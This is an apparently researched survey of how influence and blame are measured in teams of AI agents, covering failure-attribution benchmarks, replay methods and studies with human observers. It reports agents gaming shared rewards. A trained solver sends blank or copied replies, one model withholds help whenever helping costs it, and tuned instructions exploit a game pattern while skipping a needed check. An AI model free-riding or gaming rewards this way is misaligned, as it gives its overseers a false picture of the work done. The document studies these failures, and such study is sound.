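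In one problem, the pair had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. After training, the planner did the whole calculation itself but overlooked the repeated E, so it got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The solver sent a blank reply, then gave the planner's answer.

To measure influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to everything an agent had written in one step, so that the model had to predict the next step without it. The step's influence was the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the block. The researchers compared three versions of the pair on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

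- Before training, both agents had considerable influence, and the pair solved 75.0 percent of the problems.
- After training with a shared reward for correct answers, the solver had much less influence than the planner, and the score was 74.4 percent.
- With new instructions that discouraged trivial replies, the gap narrowed and the score was 75.6 percent, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

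The scores differ by only 0.6 points, or three problems, which is too little to show whether the solver's laziness mattered. The new instructions also told the planner to leave the final calculation to the solver. The solver's influence may have risen because of this change rather than because the solver became less lazy.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the laziness to the training formula, which divides each run's learning signal by its number of turns. If two correct runs take two and four turns, each turn in the shorter run counts twice as much. Runs with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula reinforced those replies more strongly. When a short run fails, dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty for each turn larger, not smaller as the researchers say, so the bias towards laziness should come only from successful runs.

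Their remedy removes this division and adds a reward for influence:

influence = ln p(next step, given the whole conversation) − ln p(next step, given the conversation without this step)

If the next step has a probability of 0.4 with the agent's contribution and 0.1 without it, the influence is ln 4, or 1.39. The paper prints the subtraction of log probabilities in the opposite order, which would penalise influence and is presumably a misprint. The researchers average the influence over steps with nearly the same meaning in other runs, so that the score depends less on wording. They also let the solver discard its earlier replies and start again, and reward this if it makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

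The table gives average scores, in percent, on seven sets of mathematics problems:

| Model size (parameters) | One trained agent | Untrained pair | Pair with the usual training | Pair with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, one trained agent did better than a pair with the usual training. This is stronger evidence than the small differences on MATH500 that the second agent wasn't contributing much. The pair with the remedy did better than both. Its solver had extra training on examples of restarting, which accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it. On a set of olympiad problems, the 7-billion-parameter pair scored 42.6 percent with the usual training and 52.3 percent with the full remedy. Removing restarts from the remedy lowered the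 score to 50.6 percent, and removing the influence reward lowered it to 45.3 percent.

### Lazy or just well organised?

A low score on this measure can reflect either laziness or a sensible division of labour. If the planner works out a correct solution and the solver checks it and agrees, the solver's reply may hardly change what comes next, so it could score about the same as a blank reply. The measure also covers only a message's effect on the next step. The solver's last message has no next step, so the measure leaves out the final answer, which alone determines the reward.

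The case for calling this solver lazy is still stronger than in most studies. It runs on the same model as the planner, so it can probably do the planner's calculations, and it contributed before training. But the study doesn't test whether more effort would have helped in the same conversations. An analyst could replace each blank reply with one from the untrained solver, let the conversation continue, and count how many more problems the pair solves.

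A later paper, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), does compare results in this way. One agent reasons about a problem and another, the solver, answers it. The reasoning agent's credit is the pair's result minus the solver's result when it answers alone. Compared with a shared reward, this raised four models' scores on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points, but the results on other problem sets were mixed. One model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 57.5 to 45 percent.

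This score still can't identify laziness, because a careful explanation and an empty message both score zero on a problem that the solver can answer alone. The method also can't test the solver in the same way, because there is no answer without a solver.

### Testing a suspect

An observer can learn more by changing the team's situation, for example by removing agents in pairs. If three robots carry a crate that needs only two, and a fourth idles, removing one carrier has no effect, and neither does removing one carrier and the idler. Removing two carriers stops the work, which shows that the carriers were redundant and not idle. If the fourth robot is a standby instead of an idler, it steps in when two carriers are removed, and the crate still moves.

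The analyst can tell from a carrier's degree of responsibility how many agents to remove at once. If the degree is 1/2, the carrier becomes essential once one other carrier is gone, so removing agents in pairs is enough. If it is 1/3, the analyst has to remove three at a time.

A second check is to raise the load. Suppose two carriers can each move ten small crates an hour, and every robot in the team earns a point for each crate that anyone moves. A third robot has done nothing so far. The table gives the number of crates it might move in an hour:

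| Third robot | 20 crates arrive | 30 crates arrive | 20 crates arrive and the others stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Free-rider | 0 | 0 | 0 or 10 |
| Broken robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping the other robots may not expose a free-rider, because it may start working once nobody else is earning its points. Sending 30 crates does expose it, because it lets ten pile up while the others' work keeps earning it points. The extra work must also be the kind that the tested robot does. More crates would not show whether the robot that puts out fires is a free-rider.

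If the suspect stays idle in both tests, it may be unable to help or may not have noticed that anything changed. An agent trained in a full team may also be confused when its teammates stop. The observer should therefore have the suspect do the task alone, make sure it can see what needs doing, and reward it for its own work.

Malenfant's experiments with language models include a test of this kind. Two agents each face a choice with one unsafe option, and only the other agent can look up which option that is. An agent that does the lookup is charged a fee and gives up the chance of a separate reward of 0.35. In one version, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that the lookup always led to a team success worth one point, and varied the agent's share of that point. The agent gains from the lookup only if its share is larger than 0.35 plus the fee.

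OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always looked up the answer when doing so would have left it slightly better off, and never did when it would have left it slightly worse off. It also identified the option with the higher payoff every time Malenfant asked. It was therefore able to help and held back only when helping would have reduced its payoff. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 identified the higher payoff equally well but still helped in 46 percent of the cases where helping left it worse off.

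Changing the task can also expose an agent that has stopped doing necessary work. Malenfant automatically improved the instructions of another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the lookup rate fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game: the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when he made the least valuable option the unsafe one. With its original instructions, the model succeeded in 89 and 100 percent of these changed games, respectively.

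Another approach is to have the agents watch each other. Heo and colleagues told agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. This helped against the most damaging culprit, but teams with no culprit served 37.5 percent fewer soups when given this instruction.

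## How is influence measured in teams of language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing, and nobody can list everything it might have written, whereas a scout that can only go left or right has one alternative to each move. Suppose a planner, a researcher and a writer prepare a sales report, and the researcher sends the writer figures for the wrong year. It could instead have sent the right figures, other wrong figures, a request for help or a blank message. The researcher's influence score can depend on which of these is used as the baseline.

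One message can also change which agents act next. If the researcher reports that it found nothing, the planner may call a web-search agent that took no part in the recorded run. The two runs then have different steps, so the analyst can't compare them one step at a time. Two runs may also differ when the analyst changes nothing.

### Reruns that differ by chance

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks. They set the language model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random, so identical runs should in principle give identical results. When they reran 536 failed runs from the start, the same failure recurred only 68 percent of the time. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. At most 64 of the 600 original runs had succeeded,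 so many of the 54 had probably been lucky. If an analyst had changed a message in one of those 54 runs and rerun it, the team would often have failed, and the analyst could easily have blamed the new message.

Part of this variation comes from rounding errors in the computers that run the model. These errors depend on how many requests the computers process together, as Shah explains in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), and a tiny error can change a word in the model's output. Outside services can also respond differently. In one rerun, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the recorded run.

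Replaying from a step removes the variation before that step. The system restarts and receives recorded model and tool replies until it reaches the step the analyst wants to change, then runs live. With the step left unchanged, this method raised the share of failures that recurred from 68 to 81 percent. The increase was largest, at 26 percentage points, in runs that reused at least nine recorded steps.

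Another option is to save a copy of the whole environment and restore it later, but the copy may leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states. They replaced the agent with a fixed program and used tools that failed at random 20 percent of the time. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases because the saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position as well removed every difference. Agreement among copies is therefore a poor check of whether the saved state is complete, and an analyst should also compare an unaltered copy with the original run.

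### Choosing what to change

Once a replay works, the analyst can change the run in several ways:

| Intervention | What it tests | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite an agent's message | Whether the content matters | The result depends on the rewrite |
| Remove the agent | Whether the team can do without it | The others may wait for a reply that never comes |
| Cut one channel | Whether the receiver uses what it gets | The same information may arrive by another route |
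| Redraw the message from the same model | Whether it mattered which of its likely messages the agent sent | An agent that always writes the same thing scores zero |

The study of the planner and solver cut a channel between agents by blocking a model's attention to one agent's text. An analyst can also keep the text and change its apparent author. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which the same wrong claim appeared either as the model's own thought or as something from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the apparent source shifted the model's correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points, so a message's influence can depend heavily on who seems to have sent it.

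Shah uses redrawing to look for the step that caused a failure. This is difficult because redrawing an earlier, harmless step can lower the chance of failure just as much. Suppose the planner's opening message makes no difference, the researcher picks the wrong year half the time, and the writer copies whatever it receives. In the recorded run, the report is wrong. Redrawing the researcher's message lowers the chance of a wrong report from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the planner's message does the same, because the researcher then has to choose again. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect, which here is the researcher's.

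That rule finds the last message that could have saved the run, which may not be the one where the mistake happened. If the writer notices a wrong year one time in five, redrawing the writer's message can also save the run, so the rule picks the writer.

Whatever the analyst changes, the altered runs need a comparison group. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a failed run to the moment before an action, replace the action and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action, which they call a paired placebo:

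effect of the edit = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five edited runs and three of five unaltered ones, the edit's effect is 20 percentage points, not 80. That difference may be due to chance, because an analyst needs about 80 runs of each kind to reliably distinguish true success rates of 80 and 60 percent. Canale and Soulis reduce this problem by averaging over 62 failures from which the agent recovered by itself only 3.5 percent of the time. Someone investigating a single failure can't average this way and may need many more replays.

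### CAIR

CAIR, or Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker, ranks the agents in a team by how much each one affects the final answer. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, start with example requests that cover everything the team does. For each request, the method has four steps:

1. Run the team once, recording every output and the order in which the agents act.
2. Have a language model rewrite one agent's output to be as different as possible while remaining a valid response to what the agent received.
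3. Let the rest of the team continue from the rewritten output.
4. Measure how much the final answer and the order of agents have changed, then repeat this for the next output.

To compare two texts, CAIR converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates a distance, which is zero for identical texts. The score is then

OC = FOC − AF × AOC

score = 0.6 × OC + 0.4 × WC

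FOC is the distance between the original and new final answers, and AOC is the distance between the agent's original and rewritten outputs. AF is the share of the run's agent calls that remain, including the current one. WC counts the changes in the order of agents, such as an added or missing call. An agent that acts several times gets the highest of its scores.

The subtraction stops an agent from scoring highly merely because the language model rewrote its output drastically. However, it also makes agents that act late appear more influential than earlier agents with the same effect on the answer. Suppose four agents work in a chain, and rewriting any output by a distance of 0.8 also moves the final answer by 0.8. AF is 1 for the first agent, so its OC is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. AF is 1/4 for the last agent, so its OC is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

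CAIR also compares each altered run with a single original run. Without repeating the unaltered run, an analyst can't tell how much of the change in the answer, or in the order of agents, would have happened anyway.

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 small teams. Ten were chains, ten had an orchestrator that handed out all the work, and ten had a router that chose one of several chains for each request. The researchers compared CAIR with eigenvector centrality, which rates an agent by its links to other well-connected agents and needs only a diagram of the connections. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each method matched a reference ranking:

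| Team structure | All agents in the right order: centrality | All agents in the right order: CAIR | Right top agent: centrality | Right top agent: CAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26 | 24 | 48 | 35 |
| Orchestrator | 0 | 24 | 100 | 100 |
| Router | 0 | 40 | 0 | 93 |

CAIR did much better than the connection diagram when the route through the team depended on the request. In the chains, the diagram was slightly better at ranking all the agents and clearly better at finding the top one. They tied at identifying the top three (76 percent), and CAIR was better at identifying the top two (84 percent against 57 percent).

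The reference ranking is an estimate. The researchers ran each team on 150 requests for every kind of task and trained a simple statistical model to predict the final answer from how much each agent had changed the text it received. They then used Shapley values to find which agents contributed most to this proxy model's predictions. The reference therefore shows only which agents' outputs correlate with the answer in recorded runs, so when CAIR's ranking differs from it, either ranking could be wrong.

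A practical test on nine teams provides better evidence. The researchers checked only the top-ranked half of the agents for toxic text, instead of all of them. With CAIR's ranking, this reduced running time by 28 percent, and the share of non-toxic outputs fell by 5 percent. The reference ranking saved a similar amount of time, but the share fell by 11 percent. CAIR thus did better than the ranking used to grade it. The researchers didn't compare this with checking a random half of the agents, or simply the last half, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from measuring influence.

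### Finding the decisive error

When a team fails, developers usually want to know which agent made the crucial mistake and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a benchmark for this called Who&When, with 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. If Z is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it succeeds, an error at step t is decisive when

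Z(recorded run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. The best of the original methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

Although this definition is counterfactual, the labels are expert judgments. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and judging which correction would have made each run succeed, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The definition also assumes that the steps after the corrected one are adjusted to be right, so it doesn't address what the team would have done next.

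Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the cases and judged 14 labels to be uncertain. In nine of the 14, the team had made several attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In one attempt, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one. Both agents were at fault, so a label that names only one of them is partly arbitrary. The researchers therefore tested suspected errors by editing the message or plan and letting the team continue. This turned 18 percent of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28 percent on another. They also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, so calling the earliest error the cause is only a convention.

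Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures of customer-service agents to find the first action that put the goal out of reach, and only 66 had one. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and such failures are normally labeled at the end of the run. A rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on several failure benchmarks, but it did little better than chance on failures with a decisive step confirmed by replay. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect where the labels tend to be.

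*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to produce the labels. A language model given the right answer works through a failed run from the start, proposing a small correction at each step without revealing the answer. The team then continues from the correction, and the decisive error is the first step whose correction leads to success. The researchers also damage a step in successful runs and label that step as decisive if the team then fails. They used the resulting set of more than 2,000 labelled runs to train a small model to find errors in new logs.

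These labels should be better evidence than an expert's reading, but the procedure doesn't account for chance differences between reruns. Suppose a failed run has a 5 percent chance of succeeding on any replay, whatever the correction. If the real error is at the eleventh step, there is a 40 percent chance that one of the ten useless corrections before it will seem to work, and the search will stop there. In damaged runs, a team may instead fail by chance after harmless damage. Repeating each replay, with and without the change, would catch many of these mistakes.

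On Who&When, the trained model chose the same step as the experts in 37.3 percent of failures from automatically designed teams and 20.7 percent of those from a hand-crafted team. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8 and 19.0 percent. These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, so they can't show whether training on replays made the model better at finding real causes.

### A language model draws the graph

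*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns the log of a failed run into an influence graph. A language model reads the log, groups the steps into nodes, and draws an arrow from one node to a later one if the later node reused the earlier one's work in a way connected with the failure. Each arrow has a note on what the later node reused and how it went wrong. In the sales report, an arrow from researcher to writer might carry the note "figures for the wrong year". A second agent then follows the arrows back from the failure, checking the log as it goes, and names the decisive step.

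The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 the same 125 failures from automatically designed teams in five forms:

| What the model worked from | Right step (percent) |
|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4 |
| Log with each agent's consecutive steps grouped together | 48.8 |
| Influence graph with fixed nodes | 52.0 |
| Adaptive graph, read all at once | 50.4 |
| Adaptive graph, explored arrow by arrow | 55.2 |

The rise from 46.4 to 55.2 percent amounts to 11 more correctly diagnosed failures out of 125. On the hand-crafted team, the full method found the right step in 29.3 percent of failures, compared with 22.4 percent using the raw log.

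The arrows may account for only part of the improvement. With the older Claude Sonnet 4, grouping the steps in the log without adding arrows raised accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 percent, and the full method reached 54.0 percent, so most of that model's improvement came from the grouping.

The arrows are not tested by intervention, either. The language model infers them from the transcript and the fact that the run failed, and another model checks that they are consistent with the log. Bakish and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reference graph to compare the arrows with. An arrow from researcher to writer is a hypothesis that the writer would have produced something different if the researcher had. An analyst could test it by correcting the researcher's figures, replaying the writer's step several times, and comparing the results with unaltered replays. The graph also leaves out influence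 unconnected with the failure, so an agent without arrows may still have shaped much of the team's work.

### Groups that can and can't see each other's choices

If most agents in a group recommend the same song, they may be copying one another, or the song may just be good. This is a version of the problem Manski described, and a log of one group isn't enough to solve it. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, separated the two explanations by running parallel groups.

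Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 language models, one group of 1,440 agents worked without knowing the others' choices. In eight groups of 720, the agents took turns and could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In another eight, the songs were also listed in order of popularity.

The researchers used the KL divergence to measure how far each song's share of the recommendations moved from its share in the independent group. Visible counts caused a clear shift for all 13 models. Groups working under identical conditions also ended up with different favourites. To see how much of this was chance, they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves, which serve the same purpose as unaltered reruns. The halves were almost identical, so chance differences between agents explained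 very little.

When the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later ones better than the independent group's preferences did, for every model. The average shift was four times as large as in a 2006 experiment with people, and nine times as large when the agents saw counts in a random order. The comparison is rough because that experiment used different songs and counted downloads.

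This design simultaneously changes what every agent in a group can see, unlike the studies of which agent or model wins a discussion. It gives strong evidence that a group's past choices influence its later ones, but it can't show whether one particular agent influenced another. To test that, an analyst could reverse a single early recommendation and rerun the group from that point many times.

### Opinions that change without a trace

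Messages can be a poor record of influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) covers 4,400 simulated discussions of policy statements in networks of 18 to 42 agents. One agent had instructions to argue for the statement, and in half of the runs a second argued against it. The others could post, comment and repost for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers asked these other agents a question with seven possible answers, from disagreement to agreement, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. An agent's stance is the average

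b = Σ pₖ (k − 1)/6

where pₖ is the probability of answer k. It runs from 0 for full disagreement to 1 for full agreement. Suppose an agent is at first certain to give the neutral fourth answer, then has a 40 percent chance of giving the sixth instead. Its stance rises from 0.5 to 0.63, although its most likely answer hasn't changed.

The agents' stances often moved in this way, but the agents rarely mentioned the change in their messages. Agents that began to spread a persuader's position had typically moved towards it in earlier rounds. An influence graph built only from messages would omit those earlier changes or date them too late.

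The simulator also recorded which posts each agent saw. In discussions with two persuaders, seeing a persuader's post predicted a change of stance in the next round, and seeing the same position relayed by another agent predicted a smaller change. The researchers describe these results as controlled associations, not as the effects of random assignment. The caution is justified, because the closer an agent was to a persuader in the network, the closer the simulator set its initial views to that persuader's. Position in the network can therefore affect both what agents see and how they respond. Showing each post to a random selection of agents would separate the effect of seeing the post from the effect of network position.

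The measurement may also affect the discussion, because the simulator uses each agent's latest stance to describe that agent's views in its next prompt. A shift in an agent's answers to the seven-point question can therefore persist even if the other agents' messages would not have sustained it. Running some discussions without this feedback would show how much of the change came from the messages alone.

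## Do influence explanations help human observers?

A person might want an explanation of a team's behaviour to predict what the team will do next, find the agent that needs fixing, or judge who was responsible for a result. They also need to know when to distrust the explanation. An explanation can help with one of these tasks but not another. For example, an influence arrow from the scout to the carrier helps an observer predict where the carrier will go, but it doesn't show which of the two to retrain if the team keeps failing.

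Researchers developed most of the influence measures described so far without testing whether they help people. Jaques and colleagues worked out the apple signals themselves from a single run, and Pieroth and colleagues compared their graph with the rules of the coin game. MACIE turns its scores into written narratives, but the experiments described earlier tested only the scores. Bakish and colleagues tested their graphs on language models, which did better with them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers in the field routinely skip tests on people. When researchers do consult people, they often ask only how confident people feel or how well they think they understand.

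### Explaining a lane change

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, which explains the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles. To explain a lane change, CEMA rewinds to a moment before it, simulates 100 ways the traffic might have continued, and looks for events that tend to accompany the lane change. One explanation might be that changing lanes saves time because the vehicle in front is slowing down.

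The researchers asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in four animated scenarios. Another 200 people then rated ten explanations per scenario on a five-point scale. These were drawn at random from five explanations by CEMA and the 25 best human ones. On average, people rated CEMA's explanations 0.16 points higher than the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When nothing marked CEMA's explanations as different, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant.

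Half of the raters answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before reading the explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group, with a standard error of 0.05. However, only about one in six of the explanations they read came from CEMA, so the increase can't all be attributed to CEMA. More trust is an improvement only if the car is trustworthy, and the study didn't test whether people could predict the car's behaviour or find a fault in it.

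In a later system called AXIS, a language model queries the simulator about counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if another vehicle had turned or hadn't been there. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, but they used another language model as the judge instead of people. Without an explanation, the judge chose a vehicle's correct goal 56 percent of the time and its correct next action 53 percent of the time. With AXIS, accuracy was 50 to 73 percent for goals and 45 to 73 percent for actions, depending on which model wrote the explanation.

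Even these mixed results may overstate the quality of AXIS's explanations. AXIS produces several drafts, and the researchers used the one that the judge had rated best. The judge based its ratings partly on a comparison with an expert's answer, which an ordinary user would not have. But the judge also marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which people might not miss. The researchers leave a study with people to future work.

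### Predicting what a team will do

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) tested prediction with people in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their diagram of a run shows each task as a node, labelled with the robots that completed it. An arrow from "put out the fire" to "rescue the victim" means that the robots put out the fire first.

Twenty people answered questions about what the robots could do and in what order, using either these diagrams or a separate flowchart for each robot. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the diagrams and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The effect size d was 0.96, meaning the average gain was almost as large as the standard deviation of the gains. But people rated the diagrams higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness.

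In a second study, 21 people read written explanations of when robots do a task, why they don't, or what they do next, and then predicted the robots' behaviour. The new explanations beat an older method on all three, with effect sizes (d) between 2.16 and 2.96. Effects that large are unusual, and the choice of comparison probably explains much of their size. The older method explains one robot at a time and leaves out conditions that only might apply, so its readers lacked information they needed. Each person also answered just two questions of each type with each method. These studies show that a good diagram of teamwork can help people predict it, but the arrows in the diagrams represent the order of tasks, not influence.

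*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses graphs whose arrows represent estimated effects in MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which each player controls many units. One graph shows that having more blue barracks leads to more blue "ranged" units (archers), which leads to fewer heavy red units. Eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen over the next few steps. They gave eight correct answers out of eight with the graph and four out of eight without it.

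The researchers describe this result as exploratory. The two conditions also differed in more than the graph. Only people without the graph could look back at earlier moments, and they also saw a score for how much each feature mattered. The graph can't show who leads, because its nodes represent numbers of units rather than agents.

### Finding the agent to fix

*MARLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a visual tool that displays influence between learned agents. The agents are traffic lights at four neighbouring junctions, and the band between two of them is wider if one has more influence on the other. The tool uses Shapley values and decision trees to describe how each agent's neural networks respond to their inputs, so it doesn't measure influence by changing one light and observing the others.

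One expert used the tool to investigate a training episode in which cars had lost less speed than in any other, although the reward was mediocre. Two of the four lights had kept the east–west road green throughout, so traffic there flowed freely while long queues built up on the other road. The expert found this fault mainly from a timeline of the signals and a replay of the traffic, not from the bands.

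The evaluation consisted of three such case studies, interviews with six experts, and a questionnaire. The experts had advised on the tool's design, so they weren't independent judges. Ten traffic-engineering students (twelve elsewhere in the paper) answered the questionnaire after using the tool to describe the agents' training and decisions. Their average agreement with each statement about the tool was above 5.7 out of 7. The researchers didn't report how many of the students' descriptions were correct, and they didn't compare the tool with another one because they knew of none similar enough.

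### Knowing when to distrust an explanation

High ratings can be misleading. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

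| Explanation | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7 |
| Picture highlighting what most affected the next action | 22.5 |

When people saw the highlighted picture, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Their ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When they saw only the next action, their more confident answers were less often right. The study looked at single agents and did not use influence scores, but someone reading an influence graph could easily be overconfident in the same way. None of the studies of agent teams described here mixed correct explanations with wrong ones to see whether people could tell the difference.

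### How people judge responsibility in a team

Psychologists have studied judgments of responsibility in more depth, though mostly for teams of people. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) began with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which reflects how close a person was to being pivotal (able to change the result alone). They argued that people also consider criticality, or how important someone seemed for the result before anybody acted.

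They asked 40 people to judge a player, A, in imaginary game-show teams. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough to succeed. The table compares two teams of four in which everyone failed:

| Rule for winning | Would A's success alone have won the game? | A's degree of responsibility | A's responsibility according to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one player must succeed | Yes | 1 | Lower |
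| All four players must succeed | No | 1/4 | Higher |

Replacing A with a player who always succeeds would make the first team win, but the second would still lose. Ranking the two cases by replacement effect would therefore reverse the participants' order. They seem to have reasoned that A was indispensable under the second rule, whereas anyone could have won the game under the first.

When the rule stayed the same, people held A more responsible if A was pivotal, meaning that A's own performance decided the result. A simple formula predicted how critical people thought A was. It gives a player full criticality if the team can't win without that player, and otherwise divides it equally among the players who could do the job. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.62 for the probability that A would be pivotal.

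Blame also depends on which teammates succeed. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) studied teams that won only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. People blamed A more for a loss when only C succeeded than when only B did. C's success was useless unless A or B also succeeded, while B's success made up for A's failure. A single score for A can't explain this difference to an observer. Lagnado and colleagues also describe a game in which people gave more blame for larger errors even when the size of the error didn't affect the result.

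Later work supports the broader view. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2014) conclude in *Attributing responsibility* that people consider whether a contribution would have mattered in other possible situations as well as in the actual one. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) find in *Making a positive difference* that how critical people judge a member to be is closely linked to how they think about responsibility. An explanation meant for someone assigning responsibility should therefore include the replacement effect, what the team needed from each agent beforehand, and which teammates could have taken over.

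People may judge AI agents differently from people. Researchers have begun to study this with imagined cases, such as one in which a person and an AI both contribute to a bank-account hack (*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 2026). The imagined case in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) is a bad loan decision, and the hypothesis is that people take more of the responsibility when their partner is an AI.

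### Reading too much into an arrow

A reader who sees an arrow from the scout to the carrier could easily conclude that the scout meant to direct the carrier. People often explain behaviour in terms of purpose, even for machines. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), telling people that a car drove itself did not significantly change how much their explanations seemed to refer to its desires, goals and intentions.

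Experts can also infer more from influence than it shows. One expert using MARLens saw that other agents strongly influenced a traffic light's actions and took this as a sign of cooperation. But one junction can influence the next without cooperating, by sending it a long queue of cars. The same expert saw a wide band from one light to another and inferred that the second was trying not to delay the first one's traffic. The evidence for this came from the critic, the network that evaluates actions during training. A separate network chooses the actions from local observations, so the critic's evaluation can't show what the light was responding to at that moment.

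A predator that blocks its teammates may have the thickest arrows in the team, so observers can mistake a thick arrow for a sign of good play. Marking arrows as positive or negative helps, but it can also confuse people. In the CausalXRL study, an expert was puzzled by negative arrows running both ways between archers and heavy units, which seemed contradictory. The arrows meant that producing more of one tended to leave the player with fewer of the other.

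An influence graph can lack an arrow between two agents because the influence is weak, redundant or too predictable to score, or because nobody tested the link. Observers can easily mistake the missing arrow for independence. The graph could show untested links as dotted lines and omit only the links that an intervention showed to be absent.

Labels might prevent some of these mistakes. A label such as "Forcing the scout left instead of right raises the carrier's chance of going left from 0.2 to 0.9" leaves less room for guessing about intention or merit than a thick arrow does. The studies described here didn't measure how often people misread influence graphs or whether such labels help.

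### A test with planted roles

None of these studies asked people to use an influence graph to find a leader, a follower or a free-rider, and possibly no published study has. To test this, researchers could program teams of five warehouse robots. Only the leader would see where the next crate will arrive. The follower would copy the leader, the free-rider would be able to carry crates but leave the work to others, and the other two would be ordinary carriers. The researchers would need to define the roles through the programming rather than influence scores, because otherwise the graph would be right by definition. They would also confirm each role by intervening.

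They would then randomly assign people to groups:

| What the group sees | What it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Video of the team | How well people do without a graph |
| Log of every action | Whether written records work as well as video |
| Influence graph alone | Whether a graph can replace video or logs |
| Video and influence graph | Whether the graph adds anything to video |
| Video and a table of the same scores | Whether drawing the scores as a graph matters |
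| Video and a graph with the robots' names shuffled | Whether people notice that a graph is wrong |

It may be hard to help observers more with influence explanations than with video. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), 200 people watched short animations and identified the relations between agents with an accuracy of 0.89 and their goals with an accuracy of 0.78. In the new study, all participants should have the same amount of time, and those with a video should be able to replay it.

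Each person would name the leader, the follower and the free-rider. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 5 chance of getting any one role right and a 1 in 60 chance of getting all three. Each person would also predict what happens if one robot stops, choose a robot to repair, rate each robot's responsibility, and say how sure they are of each answer.

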